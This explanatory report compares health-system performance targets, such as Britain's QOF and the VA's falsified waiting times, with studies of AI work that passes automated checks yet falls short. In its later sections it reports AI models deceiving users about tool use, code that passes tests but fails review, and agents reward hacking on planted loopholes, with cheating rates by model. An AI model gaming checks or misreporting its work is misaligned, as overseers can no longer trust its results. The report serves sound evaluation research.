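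Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 answers, they could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internal parameters. They also found that harmless-looking rewordings of a question could change the risk by several orders of magnitude, so a low estimate for one wording is little evidence that the risk is low for another.

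Outsiders usually can't access a model's parameters, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the rate of rare failures from the model's answers alone. The method keeps the prompts that produce the most extreme answers, generates similar ones, and repeats. If each of two rounds keeps the worst tenth, and a fifth of the final group crosses the threshold for failure, the estimated rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.2%. But the prompts are artificial, and the estimates depend on how they are generated, so Eshra and colleagues present the estimates as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as failure rates in real use.

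The most direct evidence from real use comes from OpenAI. To forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took users' conversations with an older model, removed its last answer and had the new model answer instead. An AI grader then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the rates after release. Across that model and two earlier ones, analysed in retrospect, forecasts and actual rates were closely correlated (r = 0.91). The typical error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

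The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, predicting that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model did about as well overall. The simulation was more useful for the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, beating that prediction for 8 of them. Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most such large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which they expect to be able to fix.

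Even a perfect simulation of this size would miss very rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At ten million messages a day, a failure just below that limit would happen almost 50 times a day.

All these methods make rare failures easier to count, provided that someone or something can recognise a failure. Kim and colleagues had the right answers to check against, but the other studies relied on keywords, simple measurements of the text or AI graders. If a grader can't detect that a contract summary leaves out a penalty clause, it will count every such summary as a success, however many it checks.

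### One model, many users

Once an AI system is in use, its developer has far more data than any clinic. The comparison that took the two doctors 14 years would take a little over 22 minutes with a system used ten million times a day. The developer would have to assign users at random to two versions, and people would still have to trace one in twenty misses. Rarity is then much less of a problem, and the main difficulty is finding out what happened to the users.

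A thousand doctors have different training and habits, so they tend to miss different patients, and a patient whom one doctor misjudges can see another. But one model used a thousand times can make the same mistake whenever the same situation comes up. Kim and colleagues found three cases in which a single value in a mathematics problem was involved in 81% to 86% of a model's failures. One model, for instance, kept getting the answer wrong when the problem said that 2/7 of the golf balls were blue. Taking a majority vote among many of a model's answers removed the random errors but not these repeated ones.

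A large test can also contain less information than its size suggests, because errors repeat. The rule of three assumes independent trials. If the 3,000 questions to the medical chatbot are 30 rewordings each of 100 situations, and the chatbot always gets a situation either right or wrong, the testers have in effect run only 100 trials. The upper limit is then 3%, not 0.1%. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that long conversations and AI agents break the assumption too, because each step depends on earlier ones. An agent that misreads a file early in a project may carry the mistake into every later step.

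Asking a different company's model helps less than it would if the models' errors were independent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which models from different providers chose the same wrong answer more often than they would by chance. Suppose two models each miss 3% of serious illnesses. Both would miss 9 in every 10,000 illnesses if their errors were independent, but 180 if the second model missed 60% of the illnesses that the first missed.

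How strongly models' errors are related depends on what they are compared with. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions, and the correlations between their errors were 0.74 to 0.82. Some of the models may have seen some of the answers in training. A more basic problem is that everyone gets surprising events wrong. Two forecasters who answer "50%" to every question have perfectly correlated errors even if neither influenced the other. Jo (2026) points out in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any claim of excessive agreement depends on how independent models would behave and on which models and questions the researcher includes.

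Sharing a model can still be a reasonable choice for each user. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker yet leave society worse off than less accurate but independent judgements would. One advantage of sharing is that a repeated error is easier to reproduce and one correction can fix it for every user, whereas doctors would each need retraining.

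That advantage depends on somebody noticing the error, which can be harder when everyone uses the same system. A manager can sometimes spot a careless doctor by comparing them with colleagues, as long as the colleagues don't make the same mistakes. If every clinic in a country starts using the same AI system in the same month and it overlooks the same signs of depression, no clinic will stand out.

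## What happened when health systems judged care by what could be counted?

Governments and insurers face the clinic manager's problem on a larger scale. Several have tied income, fines or managers' jobs to figures such as the share of patients with a recent blood pressure reading, or the hours patients spend in an emergency department. These schemes come close to testing whether care gets worse where nobody counts it. But most of them started across a whole country at once, so researchers had no unaffected group for comparison, and there is still much disagreement about what would have happened without them.

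### Paying British practices for what they recorded

In April 2004 the UK's National Health Service (NHS) introduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF), which linked up to a quarter of family doctors' income to 146 indicators. Just over half were clinical indicators, such as whether a practice had measured and controlled the blood pressure of patients with certain long-term illnesses. In 2007 a full score was worth about £31,000 per doctor. Doctors could exclude patients for whom they judged a target inappropriate.

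Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, asked whether doctors neglected care that QOF did not pay for. They used the records of 653,500 patients at 148 English practices to follow 42 activities, 23 of which QOF paid for. For each activity, they projected the trend from the three years up to March 2003 and compared the projection with what practices later achieved. In the scheme's first year, 22 of the 23 paid activities exceeded their projections. The largest gains, of more than 30 percentage points, were all in recording whether patients smoked. The unpaid activities stayed on trend as a group.

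By the third year, 14 of the paid activities were still above their projected levels and six were below. Unpaid measurements, such as cholesterol tests for patients with high blood pressure, were 5.6% below their projected level overall, and seven of the nine indicators were significantly below. Unpaid prescribing was also below its projected level, though only four of its ten indicators were significantly so.

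The multitask model predicts an effect in this direction, but the effect is small. Care that earned no payment was still improving, only more slowly than its earlier trend, and the improvement might have slowed anyway. Doran and colleagues checked their method by using the first two years of data to predict the third, which worked well, but their main finding depends on projecting a trend four years ahead.

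The study also covers only activities in practices' electronic records, so neglect of unrecorded care, such as asking about mood, could be larger than 5.6%.

Stephen Campbell and colleagues (2009) read patients' notes and surveyed patients. In the year after QOF began, recorded care for asthma and diabetes improved faster than before, but care for heart disease did not, and none of the three improved further over the next two years. Patients also reported slightly worse continuity of care, meaning they were less likely to see a doctor who knew them. That matters for depression because GPs often know about it from earlier visits.

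### When the payments stopped

In the fullest evaluation so far, *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*, Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 30 studies and could combine figures from 11 of them. The table shows the median change, in percentage points, from what the earlier trend predicted.

| Kind of care | One year after payment began | Three years after payment began | Three years after payment ended |
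|---|---|---|---|
| All paid indicators | +6.1 | +0.7 | −12.8 |
| Simple tasks, such as measuring blood pressure | +5.8 | +0.6 | −18.0 |
| Complex tasks, such as diabetic eye screening | +24.3 | +10.1 | −46.1 |
| Intermediate results, such as controlled blood pressure | +2.6 | −0.7 | −12.7 |
| Treatments and vaccinations | +3.8 | +3.2 | −2.8 |
| Indicators never paid for | 0.0 | −1.9 | |

Comparing results with earlier trends partly explains why paying for care appears to have achieved almost nothing after three years, while stopping the payment appears to have done great damage. Suppose a practice was checking the feet of 70% of its patients with diabetes when payment began, and that figure was rising by 3 points a year. On that trend, it would reach 79% after three years, so reaching 80% counts as a gain of only 1 point. If the practice stays at 80% and then falls to 67% after the payment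 ends, the loss counts as 13 points. Ho and colleagues point out that the gains may be underestimates, because care might not have kept improving without the money and some indicators were already close to their maximum.

The evidence for the losses is firmer, because recorded care was stable before the payments ended and there was a proper comparison group. Scotland dropped QOF in 2016 while England kept it, so Morales, Minchin and colleagues (2023) could compare 979 Scottish practices with 7,921 English ones in *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives*. Their study is one of those that Ho and colleagues used.

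It is much less clear how far the care itself changed. A practice that stops recording care may still be providing it, and QOF treated an unrecorded blood pressure as an uncontrolled one, so reported results can fall when only the record-keeping has changed. Blood pressure readings also showed signs of gaming. Those that counted towards payment were systematically lower than readings from other times of the year, and tended to be right at the target.

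Results were mixed for outcomes that practices didn't report themselves. By the third year, hospital admissions that good QOF care might have prevented had fallen by about 8% compared with other admissions, although other policies also aimed to reduce them. Deaths from the conditions that QOF covered did not fall faster in the UK than in a matched set of other countries.

### Two questions about mood

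From 2006 to 2013, QOF paid practices to look for depression in patients with diabetes or coronary heart disease. At least every 15 months, someone at the practice had to ask the patient two standard questions, about low mood and loss of interest, and enter a code to record that they had asked. The code was the same whatever the patient answered. In the last year, the indicator was worth about £800 to a typical practice. Practices in England recorded screening around 86% of these patients. To a manager looking at that figure, the problem of the depressed patient with back pain would look solved.

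McLintock, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *The effects of financial incentives for case finding for depression*, checked whether more diagnoses followed the incentives. They collected ten years of data from 65 practices in Leeds, covering about 37,000 patients with the two targeted illnesses and 101,000 with other long-term illnesses such as asthma. Between 2002–2004 and 2007–2012, new depression-related diagnoses rose from 21 to 94 a month per 100,000 targeted patients, and from 27 to 77 among the others. The paper's statistical model gives smaller increases, with odds ratios of 2.09 and 1.53, but diagnoses still rose more in the targeted group.

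The starting point exaggerates the effect of screening because it comes before QOF, and diagnoses were already rising when the screening payments began. The yearly counts are more helpful. Practices made 260 new diagnoses in targeted patients in the year before the payments, 705 in the first year, when they screened most patients for the first time, and about 435 a year after that. In other patients, the count rose from 706 to about 950. If diagnoses in targeted patients had risen only at that rate, they would have reached about 350 a year, roughly 85 fewer than practices made. With about 32,000 patients recorded as screened every 15 months, that is about one extra diagnosis for every 300 patients screened.

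This estimate is rough because the number of patients with each illness changed over the decade. It also understates the benefit if screening made doctors more alert to depression in everybody. But it suggests that counting the questions led to more diagnoses, though far fewer than one might expect from a figure of 86%.

In *Incentivised case finding for depression in patients with chronic heart disease*, Alderson, Russell and colleagues (2014) observed 63 consultations at 12 Leeds practices to study how staff screened for depression. Most were checklist reviews of the physical illness, usually with a nurse. Some staff who knew a patient recorded the screening without asking the questions, because they believed they would notice a change in mood. Others asked in a way that made it hard to say yes, such as "you have no problems coping, do you?" When one nurse asked about loss of interest,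 the patient said he had lost his wife ten years earlier. The nurse replied that this was a long time and went on to check his tablets.

In another review, a woman became distressed while talking about her attacks of low blood sugar. The nurse, who was trying to take her blood pressure, asked her to be quiet and then moved on to another QOF item. The woman later told the researcher that her mood was persistently low and that she was extremely worried about the attacks. The nurse was following a checklist that included depression, but doing so cut off a conversation that would probably have revealed it.

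The nurses cared, but one described having twenty minutes for three blood pressure readings, blood tests and a foot examination, and dreading a "yes" that would start a ten-minute conversation. Staff in nearly every practice spoke of opening a "can of worms". They seemed more likely to abandon the checklist to deal with a patient's distress in practices with below-average QOF scores, so the manager's figures would have made those practices look worse. Sixty-three consultations in one city can't show how often any of this happened, and staff may have behaved better than usual with a researcher in the room.

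The NHS withdrew the payment in 2013 because of doubts about whether such screening helps patients, a question that trials have not settled. QOF also paid for physical health checks for people with severe mental illness, with a similar result. Wilson, Rhodes and Payne (2017), in *Financial incentives improve recognition but not treatment of cardiovascular risk factors*, found that practices recognised more of these patients' risk factors for heart disease but didn't treat more of those factors.

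### Studies that found little neglect

Not every scheme drew effort away from unrewarded care. In *Can You Get What You Pay For?*, Mullen, Frank and Rosenthal (2010) compared American medical groups before and after a large insurer began paying for performance, using other groups as a control. They found no major improvement in the rewarded care and no notable disruption of the unrewarded care. This is weak evidence against the multitask problem, because a bonus that hardly changes the rewarded care is unlikely to disrupt anything else.

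Some studies of QOF found benefits outside the scheme. According to Ho and colleagues, practices paid to record risk factors or advise on smoking in one group of patients sometimes did more of the same for other patients.

Taiwan's payment scheme for diabetes is closer to the clinic example. Sung, Chung and Cheng (2023) explain in *Impact of a diabetes pay-for-performance program on nonincentivized mental disorders* that it rewards doctors on physical measures and leaves out depression. *Adding Pay-for-Performance Program to Routine Care Was Related to a Lower Risk* (2021) reports that patients in the scheme had a 27% lower risk of later depression. Better diabetes care may well protect patients' mood. But the data came from national health insurance records, which show depression only if a doctor has diagnosed it, so the figure would also be lower if doctors concentrated on blood sugar and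 asked less about mood. Patients who join such a scheme may also differ from those who don't.

### The four-hour target in English emergency departments

From 2004, English hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered this target to 95% in 2010. Managers could lose their jobs for missing it. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid about $300 for each patient who had waited more than four hours, more than twice what it earned from an average emergency patient.

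The best-known example of the harm such targets can do is the scandal at Mid Staffordshire, where many hospital patients suffered appalling care between 2005 and 2009. The Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry (2013) partly blamed the hospital's leaders, who had pursued national waiting targets, a balanced budget and the prestigious status of "foundation trust" at the expense of care. Health authorities had examined the hospital when it applied for that status, and local scrutiny committees had found no systemic failings. According to a summary of the inquiry, the truth came out partly through the hospital's death rates, but mainly because a determined group of patients and relatives kept complaining.

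The inquiry examined one hospital under several pressures at once, so it can't show the four-hour target's average effect. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019) tried to measure that effect in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* and found, surprisingly, that the target saved lives.

No hospital was exempt from the four-hour target and there were no systematic data on waits before 2004, so Gruber and colleagues estimated the target's effect from the pattern of waiting times. More than 10% of patients left in the last ten minutes before the four-hour mark. Without a target, the number of patients leaving should change smoothly from one ten-minute interval to the next. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the waits away from the threshold and used it to estimate how long patients would otherwise have stayed. The target shortened waits by 21 minutes on average for the patients it affected, and by 59 minutes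 for those whose waits it cut from over four hours to under four.

Comparing death rates is harder, because patients who would have waited longer are often sicker. Suppose that of 100 patients who leave in the fourth hour, 70 would have left then without the target and have a 2% risk of dying within 30 days, while the other 30 would have stayed longer and have a 4% risk. If the target had no effect on health, the group's expected death rate would be 2.6%. If the actual rate is 2.24%, the target has reduced deaths by 14%, the same reduction that Gruber and colleagues found.

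The calculation assumes that staff didn't choose healthier patients to hurry through. If those 30 patients had a 3% risk instead of 4%, the expected rate would be 2.3%, and most of the apparent benefit would disappear. Gruber and colleagues tested the assumption by comparing the hurried patients with the others on characteristics that the target couldn't change, such as age. They found little meaningful difference, though staff may still have chosen patients based on something that the records don't contain.

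The NHS's four-hour waiting time target did distort care. The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), in *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, reports that admissions to wards rose by about 12%. The extra patients often needed little treatment, and doctors probably admitted them to meet the target. The cost per affected patient rose by 5%. But the risk of dying within a year fell from 9% to 8.7%, or about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13, at a cost per year of healthy life that the NHS routinely accepts.

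Extra admissions, rather than shorter waits, might have saved these lives. But when wards were full, hospitals admitted fewer extra patients and shortened waits by about as much as at other times, and the effect on deaths hardly changed. The effect on deaths varied strongly with how ill patients were, and so did the cut in waiting. The gains were largest for conditions where speed matters, such as sepsis and stroke, and there were none for several cancers. In an article on VoxEU, a site for economic research, the researchers caution that these comparisons are suggestive and don't prove the cause.

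Evidence from elsewhere is less decisive. The Health Research Council of New Zealand reports that a six-hour target was associated with hundreds fewer deaths. According to Open Forum, a study of 16 Australian hospitals found that a four-hour rule reduced overcrowding but could not determine whether it reduced deaths.

This evidence is consistent with the Mid Staffordshire inquiry. A target can save lives across about 170 emergency departments while a few hospitals take staff or attention away from their wards to meet it. The English estimates also come from 2011 to 2013, when most hospitals were meeting the target, so they don't show how it affects a hospital that is far from meeting it.

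### Penalties for readmission

The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program in the United States fines hospitals if too many patients return within 30 days. Congress created it in 2010 and the fines began in 2012, at first for patients with heart attacks, heart failure or pneumonia. A readmission often means that something went wrong with the treatment or the discharge. But a hospital can also lower its readmission rate by wrongly refusing to readmit a sick patient, even if that patient then dies at home.

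Readmissions fell substantially. *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality* (2018) followed patients from 2006 to 2014 and found that deaths in hospital fell for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. Deaths in the 30 days after discharge fell for heart attacks but rose for the other two conditions. The rise had begun before the programme was announced, and it didn't speed up at the announcement or when the fines began. The paper concludes that there was no evidence of the harm critics had feared.

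*Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older* (Huckfeldt, Escarce and colleagues, 2019) covered 3,263 hospitals and also found more deaths among white patients with heart failure, but a stable trend for pneumonia. The disagreement over pneumonia suggests that the answer depends on how researchers choose and adjust their data. It also depends on which patients hospitals still admit. If hospitals began treating milder cases elsewhere, the patients they admitted would be sicker on average, and the death rate could rise without anyone receiving worse care.

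The dispute is over whether the earlier rise in deaths would have continued without the programme. If it would have levelled off, the programme may have caused additional deaths. Researchers cannot settle this with a comparison group of American hospitals because the programme covered nearly all of them. In 2023, *Unplanned 30-day readmissions, comorbidity and impact on one-year mortality* described the debate as ongoing.

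### Falsified waiting times in Phoenix

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former soldiers, had a goal of seeing patients within 14 days and wrote it into employees' performance contracts. Its computers measured the wait from the patient's "desired date", which a scheduler typed in. If a veteran rang on 1 March asking to see a doctor soon and the first free appointment was on 20 April, the scheduler could enter 20 April as the desired date, and the recorded wait would be zero days instead of 50.

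The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014) documents how widely staff at the Phoenix hospital system misrecorded patients' waits. Of 79 employees interviewed, 30 said they had entered wrong dates that produced a false wait of zero days. Eleven said they had "fixed" waits of more than 14 days or been told to. Another 28 had made or received printouts of patients' details, which staff left in desks for days or weeks before adding the patients to any official list. About 1,400 veterans were on the official waiting list for a primary care doctor, and investigators found over 3,500 more who weren't on it.

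Reviewers then examined the records of 3,409 patients and found 28 with clinically significant delays, six of whom had died. They couldn't say conclusively that the delays had caused the deaths. A whistleblower had alleged that 40 veterans died while waiting. Forty patients on the official list had died, but some people on any long list will die of causes that an earlier appointment couldn't have prevented.

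Staff and senior managers knew the figures were false, so this was gaming rather than neglect. A regional director had reported improper scheduling in 2012 and again in 2013. An honest overseer could have found the manipulation by calling a few dozen patients and asking when they had first requested an appointment. Instead, in May 2013 the VA's headquarters waived the yearly requirement for hospital directors to certify that they were following the scheduling rules. Investigators later opened cases at 93 sites and found that the manipulation was common nationwide.

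### What separates the targets that helped

The four-hour target has the best evidence of saving lives, even though it was cruder than QOF's list of indicators and staff distorted their decisions to meet it. This is largely because it counted something that was good for patients in itself. Someone with sepsis benefits from leaving the emergency department sooner for the right ward, whatever the reason for the move. Recording a code for two questions about mood helps only if the patient gets a chance to answer and someone acts on what they say.

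IFS argues that the target also helped people whose illness doctors had not yet recognised, because it applied to every patient. When the government considered replacing it with faster treatment for named conditions, IFS warned that hard-to-diagnose patients could lose this protection and that hospitals might adjust the diagnoses they recorded. In a clinic, this reasoning would favour guaranteeing every patient a minimum visit length over paying a bonus for each case of depression found, though none of these studies tested the idea.

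In the QOF data, payment also raised performance most where it had been lowest (the correlation between the starting level and the first-year gain was −0.77). In *Reduced mortality with hospital pay for performance in England*, Sutton, Nikolova and colleagues (2012) studied another scheme, which paid 24 hospitals in the north-west for better care of pneumonia, heart failure and heart attacks. They found fewer deaths than they expected from trends among other patients. All three illnesses are dangerous enough that better care could measurably reduce deaths within a month.

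Hospitals also can't easily alter a count of deaths, whereas practices reported their own QOF codes and schedulers in Phoenix typed in the dates themselves. Ho and colleagues recommend that future schemes use independent measurements instead of the data that providers submit for payment. In the London borough of Tower Hamlets, 29 of 36 practices left QOF for a local scheme that encouraged more rounded care. *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework* (Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford, 2024) reports a small but significant drop in their QOF scores. Those scores don't measure whether the practices had begun to notice more of what their patients didn't mention.

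## How often does AI work pass its check and still fall short?

AI-written software is easier to study than health targets, where researchers usually have to infer what happened to the care that nobody counted. With software, a researcher can run automatic tests on code and then ask an expert to examine the same code. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has published two such comparisons. In the larger one, experts would have rejected about half of the work that passed the tests.

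### Code that passes its tests

The smaller comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), used 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers, who decide which code changes to accept, had already done the tasks in an average of 1.3 hours and written tests for the results. METR gave the tasks to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, without showing it the tests. The model's code passed all of a task's tests in 38% of attempts.

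METR's staff then examined one attempt at each of 15 tasks. Four had passed the tests, but none was fit to merge into the project without changes.

| Fault | Attempts that passed the tests (4) | Attempts that failed (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests written for the new code | 100% | 91% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting problems | 75% | 73% |
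| Other problems, such as code that is hard to maintain | 50% | 64% |

The maintainers' tests run the code and check its results, so they can't detect that the model wrote no documentation. Faults outside the main function were about as common in work that passed as in work that failed. METR's staff estimated that the four passing attempts needed an average of 26 more minutes of work, a third of the time a maintainer had spent on a whole task. The model had saved time, but a user who trusted the tests would have thought the job was finished.

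Cheating doesn't explain these faults, because METR excluded attempts in which the model had found the maintainers' own solution. But with only four passing attempts, the true share of passing work that is fit to merge could still be as high as 53%, by the exact calculation that the rule of three approximates. The two projects also have unusually strict standards, and missing documentation would matter much less in a script someone needs for only an afternoon.

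METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is stronger evidence. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark for comparing AI models, with 500 test problems from real projects. METR used 95 of them. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5. All but 31 of the changes had passed the benchmark's tests.

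Maintainers can also reject good work, so METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers, who weren't told which changes came from an AI model, accepted 68% of the human ones. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%. The models' test scores were on average 24 percentage points higher than their adjusted scores from maintainers. Without the adjustment, the average gap is 35 points.

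The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject good AI work as good human work. They may have recognised some of the human changes, since those were already part of their projects. If so, 68% is too high and the adjusted AI scores are too low. But the gap was about the same when METR counted every change that the maintainers rated at least 80% of the way to acceptable, a standard that about 85% of the human changes met.

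Some changes were rejected for their style or for not following the project's conventions. Others broke different parts of the program or didn't solve the problem, failures that the tests are supposed to detect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had far more changes accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also had more that passed the tests without solving the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality.

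METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't have done better. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise a change after a reviewer comments. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the faults. But the comparison favoured the models in one respect, because METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, the most common fault in the 2025 study.

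The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025. The study has no maintainers' scores for later models such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, and METR cautions that newer models might have different results. The trend among the five models is also too uncertain to show whether the gap between test scores and maintainers' scores was growing or shrinking. Test scores rose about 10 points a year faster than maintainers' scores, but when METR kept only the models that were leading when they came out, the difference shrank to 4 points, with a standard error of 12.

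### What people notice when they check

METR's maintainers are experts on the code they reviewed, but many people who use AI to write software lack that expertise and still have to decide whether passing the tests is enough. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people making this decision. All of them knew at least basic Python, and each used an AI agent to complete six short tasks. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, made an error that the supplied tests caught in two more, and made an error that the tests missed in the other two. The researchers had planted the missed errors, which they called silent defects, so they knew the right answer.

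One task was to add up a customer's charges, some of which the business had approved, refunded or cancelled. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would reveal this. A participant had to spot the error in the code or test a case such as an approved charge of 50 and a refund of 50, and notice that the balance came out at 50 instead of zero.

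The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions. In 65 of the 71 cases with a silent defect and a recorded outcome, they did some checking of their own. They still fixed the defect in only 28 cases, or 39%. The other 43 went wrong at different points:

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the supplied tests alone | 6 |
| The participant checked only in a general way, such as asking the agent to look over its code | 23 |
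| The participant tested for a different problem | 5 |
| The participant's own test exposed the defect, but the participant misread the result | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

The paper's conclusion states that participants "never produced the one piece of evidence" that would have exposed a silent defect, but its own results show that they did in 35 of the 71 cases. The most common problem was that participants checked without a definite idea of what might be wrong, so even a thorough check could miss the defect.

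Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed the defect. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, and average confidence was only slightly higher when they succeeded. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.1 when they succeeded and 3.5 when they failed. An overseer may therefore learn more about whether someone has really reviewed AI work by asking what they checked than how sure they are.

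Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. The difference doesn't prove that taking longer helps, because repairing a defect also takes time. Skill also seemed to matter, though the groups were small. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, and the six beginners fixed 17%. People who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than people who rarely delegated.

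Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first three tasks. They were then shown which of their solutions had actually worked, and they fixed 51% in later tasks. They had also had more practice by then, so the feedback may explain only part of the improvement. An error that the tests caught may also have made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after such an error, but 1 of 11 when the agent had done one task correctly in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds up, people overseeing a reliable agent would be likely to miss silent defects, because most of those defects would follow a long run of good work.

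The overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. Participants fixed one defect 75% of the time and another only 8% of the time. The programs were also much shorter than most real software, which could have made the defects easier to find. Participants had little at stake, which could have made them less careful.

### More output, but how much more value?

Companies often measure AI's benefits by counting how much their programmers produce. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer went from 21 to 44 pull requests a month, so the company reached its target.

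He and colleagues conclude that developers weren't gaming the target. The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers weren't meeting the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Features and bug fixes also increased more than routine maintenance. It is less certain how much of the increase in output came from AI. By comparing developers before and after they adopted AI tools, the researchers estimate that AI raised output by a factor of about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once, and the researchers can't determine its cause.

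It is harder to tell whether quality suffered. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, rose per developer but not as a share of pull requests. AI-written changes were merged as often as others. This can be reconciled with METR's result because the company's developers could revise their work after feedback, and its reviewers were becoming less demanding.

Between early 2025 and April 2026, the company's pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them rose by only half. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over much of the work. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026, and the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99.

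A steady revert rate is weak evidence of steady quality under these conditions, because developers can only revert defects that someone notices. Suppose 4 of every 100 changes are defective and developers notice and revert half of them. The revert rate is then 2%. If the number of defective changes doubles to 8 in 100 and developers notice and revert only a quarter of them, the revert rate is still 2%, but unnoticed defects rise from 2 to 6 per 100 changes. There is no evidence that this happened at the company. He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but they acknowledge that their measures miss some defects, service failures and hard-to-maintain code.

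Human review may be declining elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 public code repositories belonging to AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, roughly the same share as in early 2024. For pull requests with signs of AI use, the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared after adjustment for how much each person contributed, which suggests that a few very active contributors caused it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% to below 30%.

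Merged pull requests are only a step towards software that people use, and He and colleagues did not measure what the extra code achieved. Suppose programmers at another company use AI to triple their coding activity, but the company makes only 50% more releases and downloads don't rise. Each release then involves twice as much coding activity as before.

Some of that extra activity may have produced code of little value. But releases also require decisions, testing and coordination, which AI may not have sped up as much, and each release may now contain more. Downloads are also an imperfect measure of value. A program that somebody writes for their own company may be very useful even if nobody downloads it, and the public doesn't need twice as many apps just because programmers can make them. Figures like these would be a good reason not to use coding activity as a measure of results, but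 they wouldn't show that the extra code was worthless.

### How often AI agents cheat

An AI agent can also pass a check dishonestly, by satisfying it while violating the task's purpose. This is called *reward hacking*, and it used to be difficult to count. For METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), researchers inspected suspiciously high scores by hand and had another AI model look for signs of cheating, but both methods raised many false alarms.

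In some newer benchmarks, each task contains a planted opportunity to cheat, and software records whether the agent takes it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) used this design to test five models on 89 computing tasks. Each model attempted every task under several sets of instructions, three of which appear here.

| Model | No warning | General warning not to cheat | Explicit ban on the planted opportunity |
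|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic condition, because an overseer can tell an agent not to cheat but can't list loopholes that nobody has found yet. The warning roughly halved the cheating rate for four of the models. Gemini's rate went up, but that could be chance, since each condition had fewer than 90 attempts. Agents also cheated more on harder tasks, whose results are often the hardest for an overseer to judge.

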